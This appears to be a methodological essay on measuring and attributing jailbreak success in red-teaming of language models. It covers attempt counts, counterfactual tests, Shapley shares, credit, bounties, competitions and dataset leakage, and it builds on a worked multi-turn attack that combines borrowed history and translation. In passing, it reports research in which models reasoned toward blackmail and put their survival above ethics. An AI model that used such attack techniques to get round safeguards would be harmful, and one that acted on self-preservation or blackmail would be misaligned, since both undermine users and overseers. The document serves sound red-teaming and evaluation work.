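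Newer experiments support the concern about numbers of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues tested a fiction-based attack with one reply per request and a rewriting attack with up to 25. The rewriting attack succeeded 64% of the time and the fiction-based attack 32%. When they limited both attacks to five replies, the fiction-based attack succeeded 66% of the time and the rewriting attack 16%. They had also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

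Monteuuis and colleagues provide a partial counterexample. Their ten-verdict rule lowered success rates by 12 to 24 points but did not change the ranking of the attacks. A ranking can therefore stay the same under a stricter standard for success when the standard changes equally for every attack. Their test set was small, though, and the result is no reason to expect rankings to stay the same when attacks get unequal numbers of attempts.

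In *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, Promptfoo, which sells testing software, accepts the argument and adds early stopping to the list of problems. Two attacks can have the same success rate while one needs far more attempts, so the company recommends reporting the median number of attempts and the cost per success.

Forked and reused conversations can easily break conceptual coherence. If the team tests M1 from the first turn and M2 from openings that already worked on M1, the two rates estimate different things. Even identical messages don't guarantee a fair comparison if the attacker adapted them to M1. Chouldechova and colleagues note that such problems are often impossible to correct afterwards without very detailed logs.

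When two models face the same requests under the same conditions, the team should calculate the difference between their results on each request and then average the differences. Miller shows that this reduces the uncertainty whenever the same requests tend to be easy or hard for both models. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that makes these paired comparisons and also handles clusters.

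### A reporting template

A report on the splitting experiment could look like this:

```
question:            how often does the attack succeed from a fresh start?
target:              M2, exact version and settings
attacker:            Ana's automated attacker, exact version
unit:                one fresh run of up to 6 turns
fresh runs:          50, in 50 families
milestone:           partial answer by turn 5, reached by 3 runs
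forks:               20 per prefix, number fixed in advance
successes:           42 of 60 forks
estimate:            42 / (50 × 20) = 4.2%
standard error:      about 2.4 points, if prefixes are equally promising
stopping rule:       every fork runs to the end
abandoned branches:  none
judge:               name, version, TPR and FPR on M2's replies
separate result:     14 of 20 replays from borrowed history,
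                     discovery run excluded
```

For a best-of-k test, the unit would be one request, and the report would add the values of k, the rate for single attempts, and the result of sending the unmodified requests k times. To compare M1 with M2, the team should fill in the template for both and look for lines that differ. The formula can correct for known differences in the judge's error rates. If the unit, the starting point or the number of attempts differs, the team should rerun one of the tests.

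## Finding which technique caused the failure

The log line for conversation C, "translation attack on M2, success", attributes the success to the technique Carla applied last. This mistake is easy to make because attackers usually stop once something works, so the last technique they tried is present in every success, whether or not it helped.

The last harmful step can also be just a consequence of an earlier one. In an example from *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), a customer-support agent receives a message with an embedded instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Issuing the refund is the harmful act, but the agent decided on it in the previous step.

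Counting the techniques in successful attacks doesn't show which one caused the failure either. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, examined ActBench, a collection of 24,000 runs for studying agent safety. In 84.9% of the successful attacks, the harmful content reached the agent through a service's response rather than a local file, but 84.6% of the labelled tasks used that route to begin with. After adjustment for other differences, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data show no clear effect in either direction.

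### Replacing one component

To find out whether a component mattered, Carla can replace it, keep everything else the same, sample M2's reply many times, and compare the success rate with that of the unmodified conversation. This is a counterfactual test, since it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

Carla needs to compare rates because a single changed outcome shows very little. *CausalFlow* (2026), which describes a debugging tool for agents, counts a step as responsible for a failure if at least one of several replacements turns the failure into a success. She couldn't safely use that rule on M2, which refuses 30% of the time even when she changes nothing. If she tried five replacements for a turn that had no influence, at least one would lead to a refusal 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵).

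She should also rerun the unmodified conversation alongside the modified ones. Pakhomov and Nijkamp show why in an experiment without a language model. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state several times. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states at a low failure rate and in 20 at a higher one. This happened because the saved states didn't include the position of the random number generator. If Carla's unmodified conversation no longer succeeds about 70% of the time, something outside the experiment has changed, and she should find it before interpreting the other results.

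The final attack on M2 had three components:

- H, the inherited history, is turns 1 to 4, from Ana's automated attacker and M1.
- M is turn 5, meaning Ben's message together with M1's partial answer to it.
- T is the translation of Carla's sixth message.

Carla sends her sixth message in every version of the test. In the version with none of the components, she sends it in English in a new conversation.

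The result depends on whether later turns stay fixed. If Carla replaces H but keeps M1's partial answer, she measures only the direct effect of having those four turns in M2's input. H may also have helped Ben get the partial answer. To include that effect, she would have to regenerate the answer at turn 5 after each replacement, which measures the total effect.

Regenerating everything after a change can make an early turn with no influence seem important, because the target also gets another chance at the later turn that decided the outcome. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which choosing again still makes a clear difference, and treats that as the point where the run became committed to failure.

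### What to put in its place

Deleting a component is the simplest way to replace it, but deletion changes more than that component. Without turns 1 to 4, the conversation is shorter, and Ben's message may refer to something that no longer exists. *ContextCite* (2024) describes a tool that deletes sentences from a model's input to see which ones the model's answer depends on. The paper gives the example of a text that mentions John and then Charlie, where deleting the sentence about Charlie makes a later "he" refer to John.

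Each replacement tests a different claim, so Carla has to decide which claim she cares about:

| Component | Replacement | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| H | Nothing | Whether having this history matters |
| H | Four harmless turns of about the same length | Whether its content matters, beyond its length |
| M | The attacker's own fifth message in A, with M1's reply | Whether Ben's version was better than the attacker's |
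| M | Ben's message with a reply that gives nothing away | Whether M1's partial answer matters |
| T | The same message in English | Whether the translation matters |
| T | The message translated and then translated back | Whether the new wording matters, apart from the language |

Pakhomov and Nijkamp list four ways to alter a history: using length-matched filler, repairing an error, planting one, and presenting identical text as if it came from a different source. They cite an experiment in which models saw the same wrong claim either as their own reasoning or as coming from a user, a tool or stored memory. The models openly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from another source. Carla could therefore test whether the apparent source of M1's partial answer matters by quoting it word for word inside a user's message.

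Handwritten replacements can make a component look less important than it is. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied the written reasoning of models in fictional scenarios where the model could blackmail someone. They inserted sentences into the reasoning, such as ones that expressed doubt or raised an ethical concern. Sentences written by hand or taken from elsewhere had little effect, and the models often ignored or quickly overrode text that didn't fit. When the researchers instead had the model generate several sentences at that point and picked one with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, and some kinds of sentence stopped the blackmail completely.

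These experiments edited a model's reasoning, and editing conversation turns may have different effects. Still, if Carla writes a bland answer for turn 5 and the success rate stays at 70%, M2 may have ignored her text. It would be safer to have M2 answer Ben's message several times and use a reply that contains no partial answer.

If M2 gives a partial answer nearly every time, resampling turn 5 will rarely remove it. *Thought Anchors* (2025) points out that a resample nearly identical to the original gives little information about the original's importance, so its measure accounts for whether the new sentence differs in meaning. Removed content can also return later, so Macar and colleagues count how many times they have to remove an idea before it stops returning. The equivalent in a conversation is to check that M2 doesn't supply the missing partial answer at the next turn.

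### Testing every combination

Suppose Carla tests all eight combinations, using deletion for H and M and English for T, and that the true success rates are as follows:

| Components present | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.02 |
| H | 0.10 |
| M | 0.05 |
| T | 0.04 |
| H and M | 0.40 |
| H and T | 0.20 |
| M and T | 0.10 |
| H, M and T | 0.70 |

Translation alone raises the rate only from 2% to 4%, but removing it from the full attack lowers the rate from 70% to 40%. The two effects differ because translation is combined with other techniques in the full attack.

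Removing H from the full attack lowers the rate by 0.60, removing M lowers it by 0.50, and removing T lowers it by 0.30. These drops add up to 1.40, although the whole attack gained only 0.68 over the bare message. The total is too high because the components work together, so removing one also removes whatever it achieved jointly with the others. Adding each component alone to the bare message produces gains of 0.08, 0.03 and 0.02, which leaves most of the 0.68 unexplained.

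The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation, is a compromise between the two. A component's Shapley value is the average amount it raises the success rate when the components are added one at a time, taken over all six possible orders. In the order H, M, T, the history adds 0.08, Ben's turn 0.30 and the translation 0.30. In the order T, M, H, the translation adds 0.02, Ben's turn 0.06 and the history 0.60.

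In general, let n be the number of components, S a set of components that doesn't include i, |S| the size of that set, and v(S) the success rate when only the components in S are present:

```
share of i = Σ  |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!  ×  [v(S with i) − v(S)]
             S
```

With three components, the weight is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when it contains one component and 1/3 when it contains two:

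```
H: 1/3 × 0.08 + 1/6 × 0.35 + 1/6 × 0.16 + 1/3 × 0.60 = 0.312
M: 1/3 × 0.03 + 1/6 × 0.30 + 1/6 × 0.06 + 1/3 × 0.50 = 0.237
T: 1/3 × 0.02 + 1/6 × 0.10 + 1/6 × 0.05 + 1/3 × 0.30 = 0.132
```

Apart from rounding, the shares add up to 0.68. The inherited history gets 46% of the gain, Ben's turn 35% and the translation 19%.

The shares don't show how the components combined, which is often more useful to know. If the separate gains from H and M had just added up, the pair would have reached 0.02 + 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.13. It reached 0.40, so the interaction between H and M is 0.27. The interaction is 0.08 for H and T and 0.03 for M and T. A further 0.17 appears only when all three are present. Combinations therefore account for 0.55 of the 0.68, and about half of that comes from the history and Ben's turn together, so an engineer at M2's company might reasonably start with that pair.

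Interactions depend on the scale, though. A success rate can't exceed 100%, and low rates leave little room for separate effects to show, so some people prefer odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. H multiplies the odds by about 5.4 and T by about 2.0. If their effects multiplied, H and T together would succeed 18% of the time, close to the actual 20%. The same calculation predicts 9.7% for M and T, which actually succeed 10% of the time, but only 22% for H and M, which succeed 40% of the time. Only the interaction between the history and Ben's turn is clear on both scales, so it is the safest pairwise interaction to report.

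### How many runs this takes

Twenty runs of each of the eight combinations make 160 runs, and that is fewer than Carla needs. The standard error of the difference between 70% and 40% is

```
√(0.70 × 0.30 / 20 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 20) = 0.15
```

The translation's effect of 0.30 is therefore only two standard errors from zero. If Carla repeated the experiment many times, the usual 5% significance test would detect the effect about half the time. With 40 runs per combination, the test would detect it about 80% of the time.

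The shares are also imprecise. With 20 runs per combination, the translation's share of 0.132 has a standard error of about 0.06. The difference between the shares of H and M is 0.075, with a standard error of 0.07, so the experiment can't show that the history mattered more than Ben's turn. Publishing the shares to three decimals without this warning would make them look more precise than they are.

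If Carla only wants to know whether the translation mattered in her attack, she can divide the 160 runs between the full attack and the version without translation. The standard error then falls to 0.075, and the same difference is four standard errors from zero, but she learns nothing about the other questions.

Each extra component doubles the number of combinations. Splitting M into Ben's message and M1's answer would take 16 combinations, and ten components would take 1,024. Shah's program reduces the computation by sampling random orders and pairing each with its reverse. But *TracLLM* (2025), which applies similar methods to long inputs, notes that Shapley estimates from few sampled orders perform poorly and that sampling many orders takes a great deal of computation. A red team will usually do better to group turns into a few meaningful components.

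### When either technique would have been enough

Testing by removal can miss real causes. Suppose another attack uses role-play and an encoding. It succeeds 2% of the time with neither, 70% with either one alone and 72% with both. Removing either one lowers the rate by only two points. In cases like this, which philosophers call overdetermination, someone who tests one removal at a time will conclude that neither technique mattered, although removing both takes away nearly all the success.

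Redundancy causes the same problem in practice. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether deletion could show what had driven a claim in a model's answer, using a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Deleting one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models. ContextCite, which fits a simple additive model to the results of many random deletions, scored 0.51 on one model with 64 deletions per claim. When several passages contained the same fact, or the model could state it without them, deletion barely changed the answer, whichever passage had been responsible.

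Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's 2005 definition of actual causation covers such cases. Roughly, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if both occurred and the outcome would have depended on the event under some permitted change to the surrounding circumstances. The change must not produce or prevent the outcome by itself, and the cause must contain no unnecessary parts. With the encoding switched off, the attack depends on the role-play, so the role-play is a cause. The encoding is a cause by the same reasoning. Halpern's 2015 version allows circumstances to be held only at their actual values, so the two techniques are a cause together, and each is part of that cause.

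The definition also uses facts that can be found in a log. Suppose a script sends a message in English and sends a translation only if the target refuses. The target complies with the English message. Without that message, the failure might still have happened, because the script would have sent the translation, which might have worked. But the log shows that the script never sent the translation. If we hold that fact fixed, the failure depends on the English message, so that message is the cause.

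Hana Chockler and Halpern added a measure of responsibility in 2004. An event's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that event. In their example, a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. Five other voters would have to switch before any single vote could decide the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the vote is 6 to 5, each voter in the majority has a responsibility of 1. These degrees aren't shares, so they needn't add up to 1.

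This theory needs an outcome that either happens or doesn't, so a team applying it to success rates has to set a threshold. For conversation C, the answer depends heavily on the threshold:

| The attack "works" if it succeeds at least | Smallest combinations that work | Responsibility of H | Of M | Of T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of the time | H with M; H with T | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 30% of the time | H with M | 1 | 1 | 0 |
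| 50% of the time | H with M and T | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a 15% threshold, either Ben's turn or the translation is enough, but at 50% the attack needs both. A team should choose its threshold before seeing the results, and for a practical reason, such as the rate at which it would delay a release.

Provenance semirings, which database researchers Todd Green, Grigoris Karvounarakis and Val Tannen introduced in 2007, provide a compact notation for the second column. Every input has a symbol, multiplication joins inputs that a result needs together, and addition separates alternative ways of deriving it. The three rows become H·M + H·T, H·M, and H·M·T, and the role-play and encoding attack becomes R + E. Replacing a component's symbol with zero shows whether the attack works without it. In the first expression, removing T leaves H·M, so the attack still works at that threshold, but removing H reduces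 the expression to zero, so the attack fails.

The Shapley value alone can't show whether two techniques work only together or each suffice on their own. It assigns each technique half the gain in both cases. An engineer needs to know which case applies, because blocking one technique stops the attack if both are needed but does almost nothing if either suffices.

A database can produce these expressions automatically because it follows known rules. A language model doesn't, so a team has to work out the expression from experiments. A lineage graph showing that M2 received H, M and T isn't enough to write H·M·T. The basic notation also has no subtraction, so it can't describe a translation that makes an attack less likely to work.

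### Are Shapley shares causal claims?

One objection to the Shapley value is that its equal division of joint effects is a convention, and nothing in M2 corresponds to the statement that the translation caused 19% of the gain. The convention does follow from reasonable conditions. The Shapley value is the only division in which the shares add up to the total, a component that never changes anything gets zero, interchangeable components get the same amount, and the shares for a sum of two outcomes are the sums of the separate shares. That is a good reason to use it for accounting, but it doesn't show that the shares describe a causal mechanism.

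The shares also depend on which orders Carla averages over. Ben's message was written to follow the first four turns, so it may make no sense as the start of a conversation. If Carla considers only the three orders in which H comes before M, the history's share falls to 0.107, Ben's rises to 0.433, and the translation's becomes 0.140. Ben now gets most of the gain, although the eight success rates are the same. A combination that no attacker would use probably deserves little weight in a security report, even if the full average arguably treats the components more evenly.

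The shares also depend on how a team divides up the conversation. If Carla treats everything she inherited as one component, that component gets 0.52 and the translation's share rises from 0.132 to 0.16, even though she hasn't changed the translation or any of the results.

Shah gives a more practical defence of Shapley shares by testing them on a simulated run that failed only if two steps both went wrong. Those steps received shares of 0.44 and 0.45, and a third received about zero. The shares summed to 0.909, close to the true total of 0.91, while the effects measured one step at a time added up to too much. This is good evidence that the calculation works when the right answer is known, though he validated it only on simulations of this kind.

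The objections mostly disappear if the report puts the table of success rates first and presents the shares as one summary of it. Other people can check a causal claim such as "removing the translation lowered the rate from 70% to 40%", but "the translation was 19% responsible" has no definite meaning unless the report also states the orders, components and replacements used to calculate it.

### Can a model find the cause by reading?

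Experiments take hundreds of requests, so many teams would prefer to give the transcript to a language model and ask it what went wrong. Researchers have mostly tested this on failed agent tasks. The Who&When benchmark, from 2025, contains 184 such failures by teams of AI agents. Of these, 126 come from automatically generated teams and 58, with longer transcripts, come from hand-built teams. For each failure, annotators marked the earliest error that, if corrected, would have let the task succeed.

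Early methods found the exact step in at most 25.5% of cases in one part of the benchmark and 8.8% in the other. Newer methods are better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods, each with three recent models. Giving the model the whole transcript at once found the exact step in 15% to 18% of cases. The paper's own method, which traces how information and errors pass between steps, found it in 49% to 53%.

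If an answer within three steps of the right one counts as correct, the simple method scored 61% to 73% and the elaborate one 69% to 72%. A plain reading is therefore a decent way to narrow down a long transcript, but it helps less in a six-turn conversation, where three steps either way covers most of the transcript.

In *SIRCA*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models propose repairs and judge whether each would have worked, without running any of them. GPT-5.6 Sol found the exact step this way in 42.1% of the automatically generated cases and 27.6% of the hand-built ones. Across five models, there was no clear link between general ability and accuracy.

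Some of the errors may be due to the benchmarks. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently annotated 289 runs disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. The paper argues that models score badly largely because benchmarks accept only one answer. A model sampled several times gave different answers that matched different experts' views fairly well. This is encouraging for collecting plausible explanations, but agreement with experts doesn't show that an explanation is true.

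Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, checked failures by replay. Of 596 failures by customer-service agents, only 66 (11%) had a step after which the goal could no longer be reached. In the others, the agent mostly gave up, and the label marked where it did. A rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of these runs. On failures with a decisive step that replay could confirm, its accuracy fell to near chance. A method can therefore score well on a benchmark while making the same mistake as in Carla's log line.

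Other researchers plant the error themselves so that they know which step it is in. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures, each made by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting an error. Deng and colleagues' method found the exact step up to 80.3% of the time on 300 of the benchmark's text cases. But planted errors can leave traces in a step's wording. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier that processed one step at a time and so couldn't compare steps. It found 95% to 100% of the planted errors in two of the benchmark's agent systems. In one of those systems, three general-purpose models found 56% to 59%. Models trained on that system's labels scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error.

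Complete records help more reliably. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 agent failures with the full input to every step. One method found the exact step responsible in 30% of cases with the complete records and 17% with only the agents' outputs. Letting it rerun parts of the task raised the score to 33%. The gain from rerunning is small, but the reference answers came from experts reading the traces, so if the reruns found causes that the experts had missed, the score would not reflect it.

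Red teams want to know how much each technique contributed to a successful attack, and none of these benchmarks tests that. A transcript of C doesn't show how M2 would have responded to the same message in English, so a reader, human or model, has to guess.

Reading is better suited to questions that can be answered from the transcript. The UK's AISI studied 6,390 transcripts of models attempting cybersecurity tasks and found that one model had refused to engage in about 30% of its attempts. AISI therefore couldn't say whether the model could solve the tasks it hadn't attempted. Even for questions that can be answered from a transcript, AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* advises teams to compare a model's readings with a sample that people have checked.

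The target's own explanation for its behavior still needs to be tested. In the blackmail scenarios, some models' reasoning included statements that their survival took precedence over ethics. Macar and colleagues continued the reasoning 100 times from each sentence and found that these statements had almost no effect on whether the model blackmailed anyone, while sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect. If M2's explanation is that it complied because the request was in another language, that is a hypothesis to test.

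*DoVer* (2025) has a model propose where a run went wrong, then tests that diagnosis by changing that part and running the task again. A red team can do the same, using the model's guesses to decide which tests to run first, as long as nobody reports a guess as the result.

### A procedure, and what each result allows a team to say

1. Confirm that the original reply was a failure. Write down the components, the claim to test and the number of runs.
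2. Choose a replacement for each component. Read the altered conversations to check that they still make sense.
3. Run the unmodified attack, the bare message, and the attack with each component replaced in turn. With three components, this takes five of the eight combinations.
4. If no single replacement makes much difference, replace components in pairs to look for overdetermination.
5. If the components seem to work together, run the remaining combinations. Mix all the runs in random order, so that a change at the provider doesn't affect only one combination.
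6. Hide the combination from the judge where possible, and check its verdicts on translated replies separately. A judge that mistakes a translation for an answer will make T look effective.
7. Report every success rate with its number of runs. Add interactions and Shapley shares only if somebody needs them, and state the replacements and orders behind them.
8. Repeat the comparison with new openings and messages before making a claim about the technique in general. More runs of the same conversation can't supply this evidence.

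| Evidence | Wording it supports for the translation in C |
|---|---|
| The log lists the technique | "The attack included a translation." |
| A person or model read the transcript | "The translation is a suspected cause." |
| The team replaced it and compared success rates | "In this conversation, using the translation instead of English raised M2's compliance by 30 points (95% interval 1 to 59)." |
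| The team tested every combination | "The translation added 30 points after the history and Ben's turn, but only 2 points alone." |
| The team repeated the test across many unrelated conversations | "Translation raised M2's compliance by this much, on average, in attacks of this kind." |

If Carla removes the translation and sees no clear drop, she can write "we found no effect of this size" and give the interval. She should write "the translation didn't matter" only if the interval rules out any effect large enough to care about and she has checked that no other component could have taken the translation's place.

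## Giving credit and passing transcripts on

If a team divided the credit for the attack on M2 by Shapley shares, the inherited history would get 46%, Ben's turn 35% and the translation 19%. Carla's 20 replays would get nothing because they didn't make M2 any more likely to comply, but without them nobody would know whether the finding was a fluke. M1 wrote half of the inherited messages. If its partial answer at turn 5 was the main reason M2 complied, Ben would get much of his 35% for a reply he didn't write.

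Carla discovered M2's weakness and tested how often it appeared, Ben adapted an attack that was failing, and programmers built the tool that wrote the first four messages. These contributions can't be measured in the same unit, so a list of who did what is more useful than percentages.

### Two lists of roles

Software security already has a list of credit types. The CVE Program defines them for entries in CVE, its public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A finder identifies the vulnerability, a reporter notifies the vendor, and an analyst checks that the report is accurate. Other types cover coordinators, sponsors, tools, and the people who write, review or test a fix.

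Many scientific journals use CRediT, a set of 14 roles. *CRediT role descriptors*, from the standards body NISO, defines Investigation as carrying out the research, Validation as checking that results can be reproduced, and Software as programming. NISO says CRediT is "not designed to determine authorship", so the roles don't establish whose name goes on the report.

Suppose Carla reports the weakness to the company that makes M2, after Ben has checked the verdicts on her replays. The two lists then give different results:

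| Contributor | CVE credit type | CRediT role |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, who ran the attacker on M1 | None that clearly fits | Investigation |
| Ben, who wrote turn 5 and checked the verdicts | Analyst, for the checking only | Investigation, Validation |
| Carla, who attacked M2, replayed the result and reported it | Finder, reporter | Investigation, Validation |
| The automated attacker | Tool | None |
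| The attacker's authors | None that clearly fits | Software |

The CVE credit types and CRediT differ mainly on Ana and Ben. A CVE entry covers one flaw in one product, here M2, which neither of them tested. CRediT covers work on a whole project, so their experiments on M1 count. Under the CVE types, Ben gets credit for checking verdicts but not for the message that got a partial answer. A CVE entry can also name the attacker program, whereas CRediT can name its programmers.

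Neither list has a role for "somebody whose conversation this one continued". A team can add that line itself, and software can fill it in by following the source pointers back from C:

```
finding:      M2 complies at turn 6 of C
found by:     Carla
built on:     Ben's turn 5; turns 1 to 4 of Ana's automated run
checked by:   Ben (verdicts on 20 replays)
tools:        automated attacker, with version and authors;
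              translation converter
reported by:  Carla
```

"Built on" records ancestry, not cause, and it can miss people whose work helped without being copied, unless somebody wrote a note about it.

Automatic credit has a similar weakness. According to GitHub's *Security advisories now have multiple types of credits* (2023), the site applies the "reporter" label to anyone credited after submitting a private report. The label only records who submitted the report, so if Ben files it while Carla is on holiday, somebody has to add her as the finder. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* likewise offers public credit to "the reporter", by name or alias, on request. Carla should therefore ask Ana and Ben whether they want to be named and, if they do, name them in the report itself.

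### Bounties and flaw reports

Bounties tend to use a simpler rule and pay the first person to succeed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, meaning a single prompt that got the model to answer all five biology safety questions from a clean chat. OpenAI could choose to give smaller awards for partial wins. The previous year's version, the *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), also had a fixed prize of $10,000 for the first team to get all the questions answered using several prompts.

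Conversation C wouldn't have qualified for the 2026 prize, even if M2 had been the model in scope and had answered every question. It takes six turns and starts from borrowed history instead of a clean chat. If an attack like C did qualify, the $25,000 would go to whoever finished it first, and the rules wouldn't require that person to share the money with Ana or Ben.

A rule like this is easy to apply and gives people a reason to report quickly, but it also discourages the kind of work that produced C. If Ben and Carla were competing, Ben would be foolish to show Carla B before he had finished with it. A team that wants people to build on one another's transcripts should probably reward the group, or set aside some reward for openings that others later use.

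OpenAI (2026) also runs a public Safety Bug Bounty, which excludes ordinary jailbreaks but accepts attacks in which outside text hijacks an AI agent. The hijack has to work at least 50% of the time. The announcement doesn't specify the number of tries, which can strongly affect whether an attack qualifies. An attack with a true success rate of 40% has about a 37% chance of succeeding in at least 5 of 10 tries, but only about a 3% chance of succeeding in at least 50 of 100.

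Carla also has to decide where to send her report. M1 gave a partial answer and M2 complied, so two companies may need to know. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that they collect different information. OpenAI's form on the platform Bugcrowd had four required fields, while the US cybersecurity agency CISA's had 18 to 20. Developers said they need to know the model's version and how the user accessed it, but most forms had a field only for the model's name or left the rest to free text. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when their models may share a weakness.

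They propose a single form with six required fields and up to 30 in total. It produces a machine-readable report that the person can download or send to several developers, databases and security agencies at once. They haven't yet measured whether it leads to more or better reports. Wider sharing could make one discovery look like several if the same finding reaches a database by different routes. Carla can prevent this by putting the same finding identifier in every copy, together with the identifiers of C and its sources.

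### Copied attacks in a large competition

Competitions have to deal with copying on a much larger scale. From March 8 to April 6, 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a public challenge to make AI agents break their rules. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 of those attempts succeeded.

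Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* offered $171,800 in prizes. On the main leaderboards, each person could score once for each combination of model and target behaviour, and speed broke ties. A person could therefore earn another point by adapting a successful attack to a different model or behaviour, but not by repeating it on the same model.

Participants shared some of the money in proportion to their successes. In Gray Swan's example, a $15,000 pool and 3,000 successes would mean $5 per success. At that rate, someone who adapted one template to 60 combinations would earn $300, the same as the bonus for being first to break a model on every behaviour in a week's set.

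Gray Swan banned participants from sharing successful attacks until 30 days after the event, but its rules contained no test for whether one participant had copied another. It also banned automation and required participants to write every submission by hand. Conversation C would have broken this rule because a program wrote its first four messages.

Many of the attacks were adaptations. The researchers turned each successful single-turn attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then linked attacks on different behaviours if their similarity score was above 0.9 (the maximum is 1). They found clusters of nearly identical attacks that worked on at least five behaviours and two models. One template, which needed only a new request swapped in, worked on 58% of the behaviours tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

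In a follow-up competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed duplicates by comparing MD5 hashes of attacks on the same model and behaviour. That left 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes from 464 people. Attacks that differed by only a comma were still counted separately, as were identical attacks on different models.

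The largest cluster of near-copies contained 63 successful attacks, all sent by one person, which covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. Whether to count them as one discovery or 63 depends on the purpose. Each success is a separate problem for a developer that needs to fix nine models, but 63 is far too high for someone counting how many different ideas the competition produced. Dziemian and colleagues say they weren't sure how to remove repeated uses of a strategy, so they left them in.

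Another cluster had 19 attacks from nine people, and the wording alone can't show whether they copied one another. A simple improvement would be to let participants enter the identifier of an earlier attack they adapted, and to give its author some credit. Participants would have little reason to fill in the field if they lost points for doing so.

Lineage also matters across events, because the competition now recurs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a model from the company Reflection, lists further rounds up to August 2026. An attack from an earlier round will look new in a later one unless someone compares the two rounds.

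### What gets lost on export

Transcripts often end up as datasets that other people use to train safety filters or test new models. These people may know nothing about the operation that produced the transcripts.

General AI datasets show how licence restrictions can be lost when data is passed on. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) traced the sources and licences of 44 collections, containing 1,858 datasets for fine-tuning language models. On popular hosting sites, it found that more than 70% of licences were missing and that error rates exceeded 50%. The initiative then extended its work to speech and video, and in late 2024 it reported that fewer than a third of the datasets it had traced carried restrictive licences, although over 80% of their source content carried non-commercial restrictions.

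Red-team transcripts can lose restrictions in the same way. OpenAI's biology bounty puts all prompts, replies and findings under a confidentiality agreement. If Ben had first written his message for that bounty, B and C would both contain confidential text, but Carla could not tell from the wording. The record should attach the restriction to Ben's original message, so a program can search forward from it and flag every conversation with a copy.

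Credit also gets lost on export. Syed (2026), in *Reporter attribution is absent from GitHub's machine-readable vulnerability records*, checked all 4,889 CVE records published in a two-week period. Only 46.9% included credits. For 238 records that GitHub had issued, the matching web page publicly credited somebody but the machine-readable record did not. Syed then followed 43 records that did have credits into the US National Vulnerability Database. All 43 appeared there without their credits, because the database's format has no field for them.

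GitHub had known about its gap since January 2023, and said in March of that year that including credits would have made the work two to three times as large. The Linux developer Greg KH (2026), replying to Syed under the same title, wrote that most organisations issuing CVE records leave the credit field empty, partly because of the "squabbling" over who belongs in it.

C could lose its lineage in the same two ways. A program might leave the source pointers out of the exported file, or the file format might have nowhere to put them. Many chat formats have only the roles "user" and "assistant", so PyRIT's `simulated_assistant` would have to become "assistant", and M1's five replies would look like M2's. Anyone using the dataset to study how M2 talks would then be looking mostly at M1's replies.

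Croissant, a metadata standard from the industry consortium MLCommons, can help with the format. It describes a dataset's licence, its creators, its files and the fields in each record in a machine-readable file. A red team can declare fields for the family, the immediate source and the author of each reply, so that other people's software can find them. But Croissant describes only what the team exports, so if the pointers were already missing, a valid Croissant file will still describe a dataset without lineage.

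It's worth testing an export by importing it into an empty database. The team can then try to trace C back to A and check that M1 is still listed as the author of the first five replies.

### Splitting a dataset by family

Suppose a company trains a filter to recognise attacks, using 80% of the conversations for training and keeping 20% for a test. If it assigns each conversation at random, there is about a 99% chance that C and its 20 replays will be split between the two sets. The chance that all 21 land in the training set is 0.8²¹, or about 0.9%, and the chance that all land in the test set is practically zero. Even a family of two has a 32% chance of being split.

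All 21 conversations are identical up to M2's last reply. A filter that had memorised Carla's message would pass this part of the test without learning anything about attacks in general. Researchers call this leakage, because information about the test has got into the training data.

The solution is to assign whole families at random. If some families are much larger than others, the two sides won't be exactly 80% and 20%, and the team may need to balance them by hand. Splitting individual conversations at random can still be appropriate if the company only wants to know whether its filter catches fresh replies to attacks it has already seen, but the company should say so when it reports the result.

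The size of the error varies a great deal. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026), about programs that sort companies' purchases into categories, found that a leaking split raised the accuracy of models trained on word patterns by 0.8 to 8.6 percentage points compared with a leak-free one. That may understate the problem for forked conversations, because the leak-free split kept identical items from appearing on both sides but still allowed near-copies to.

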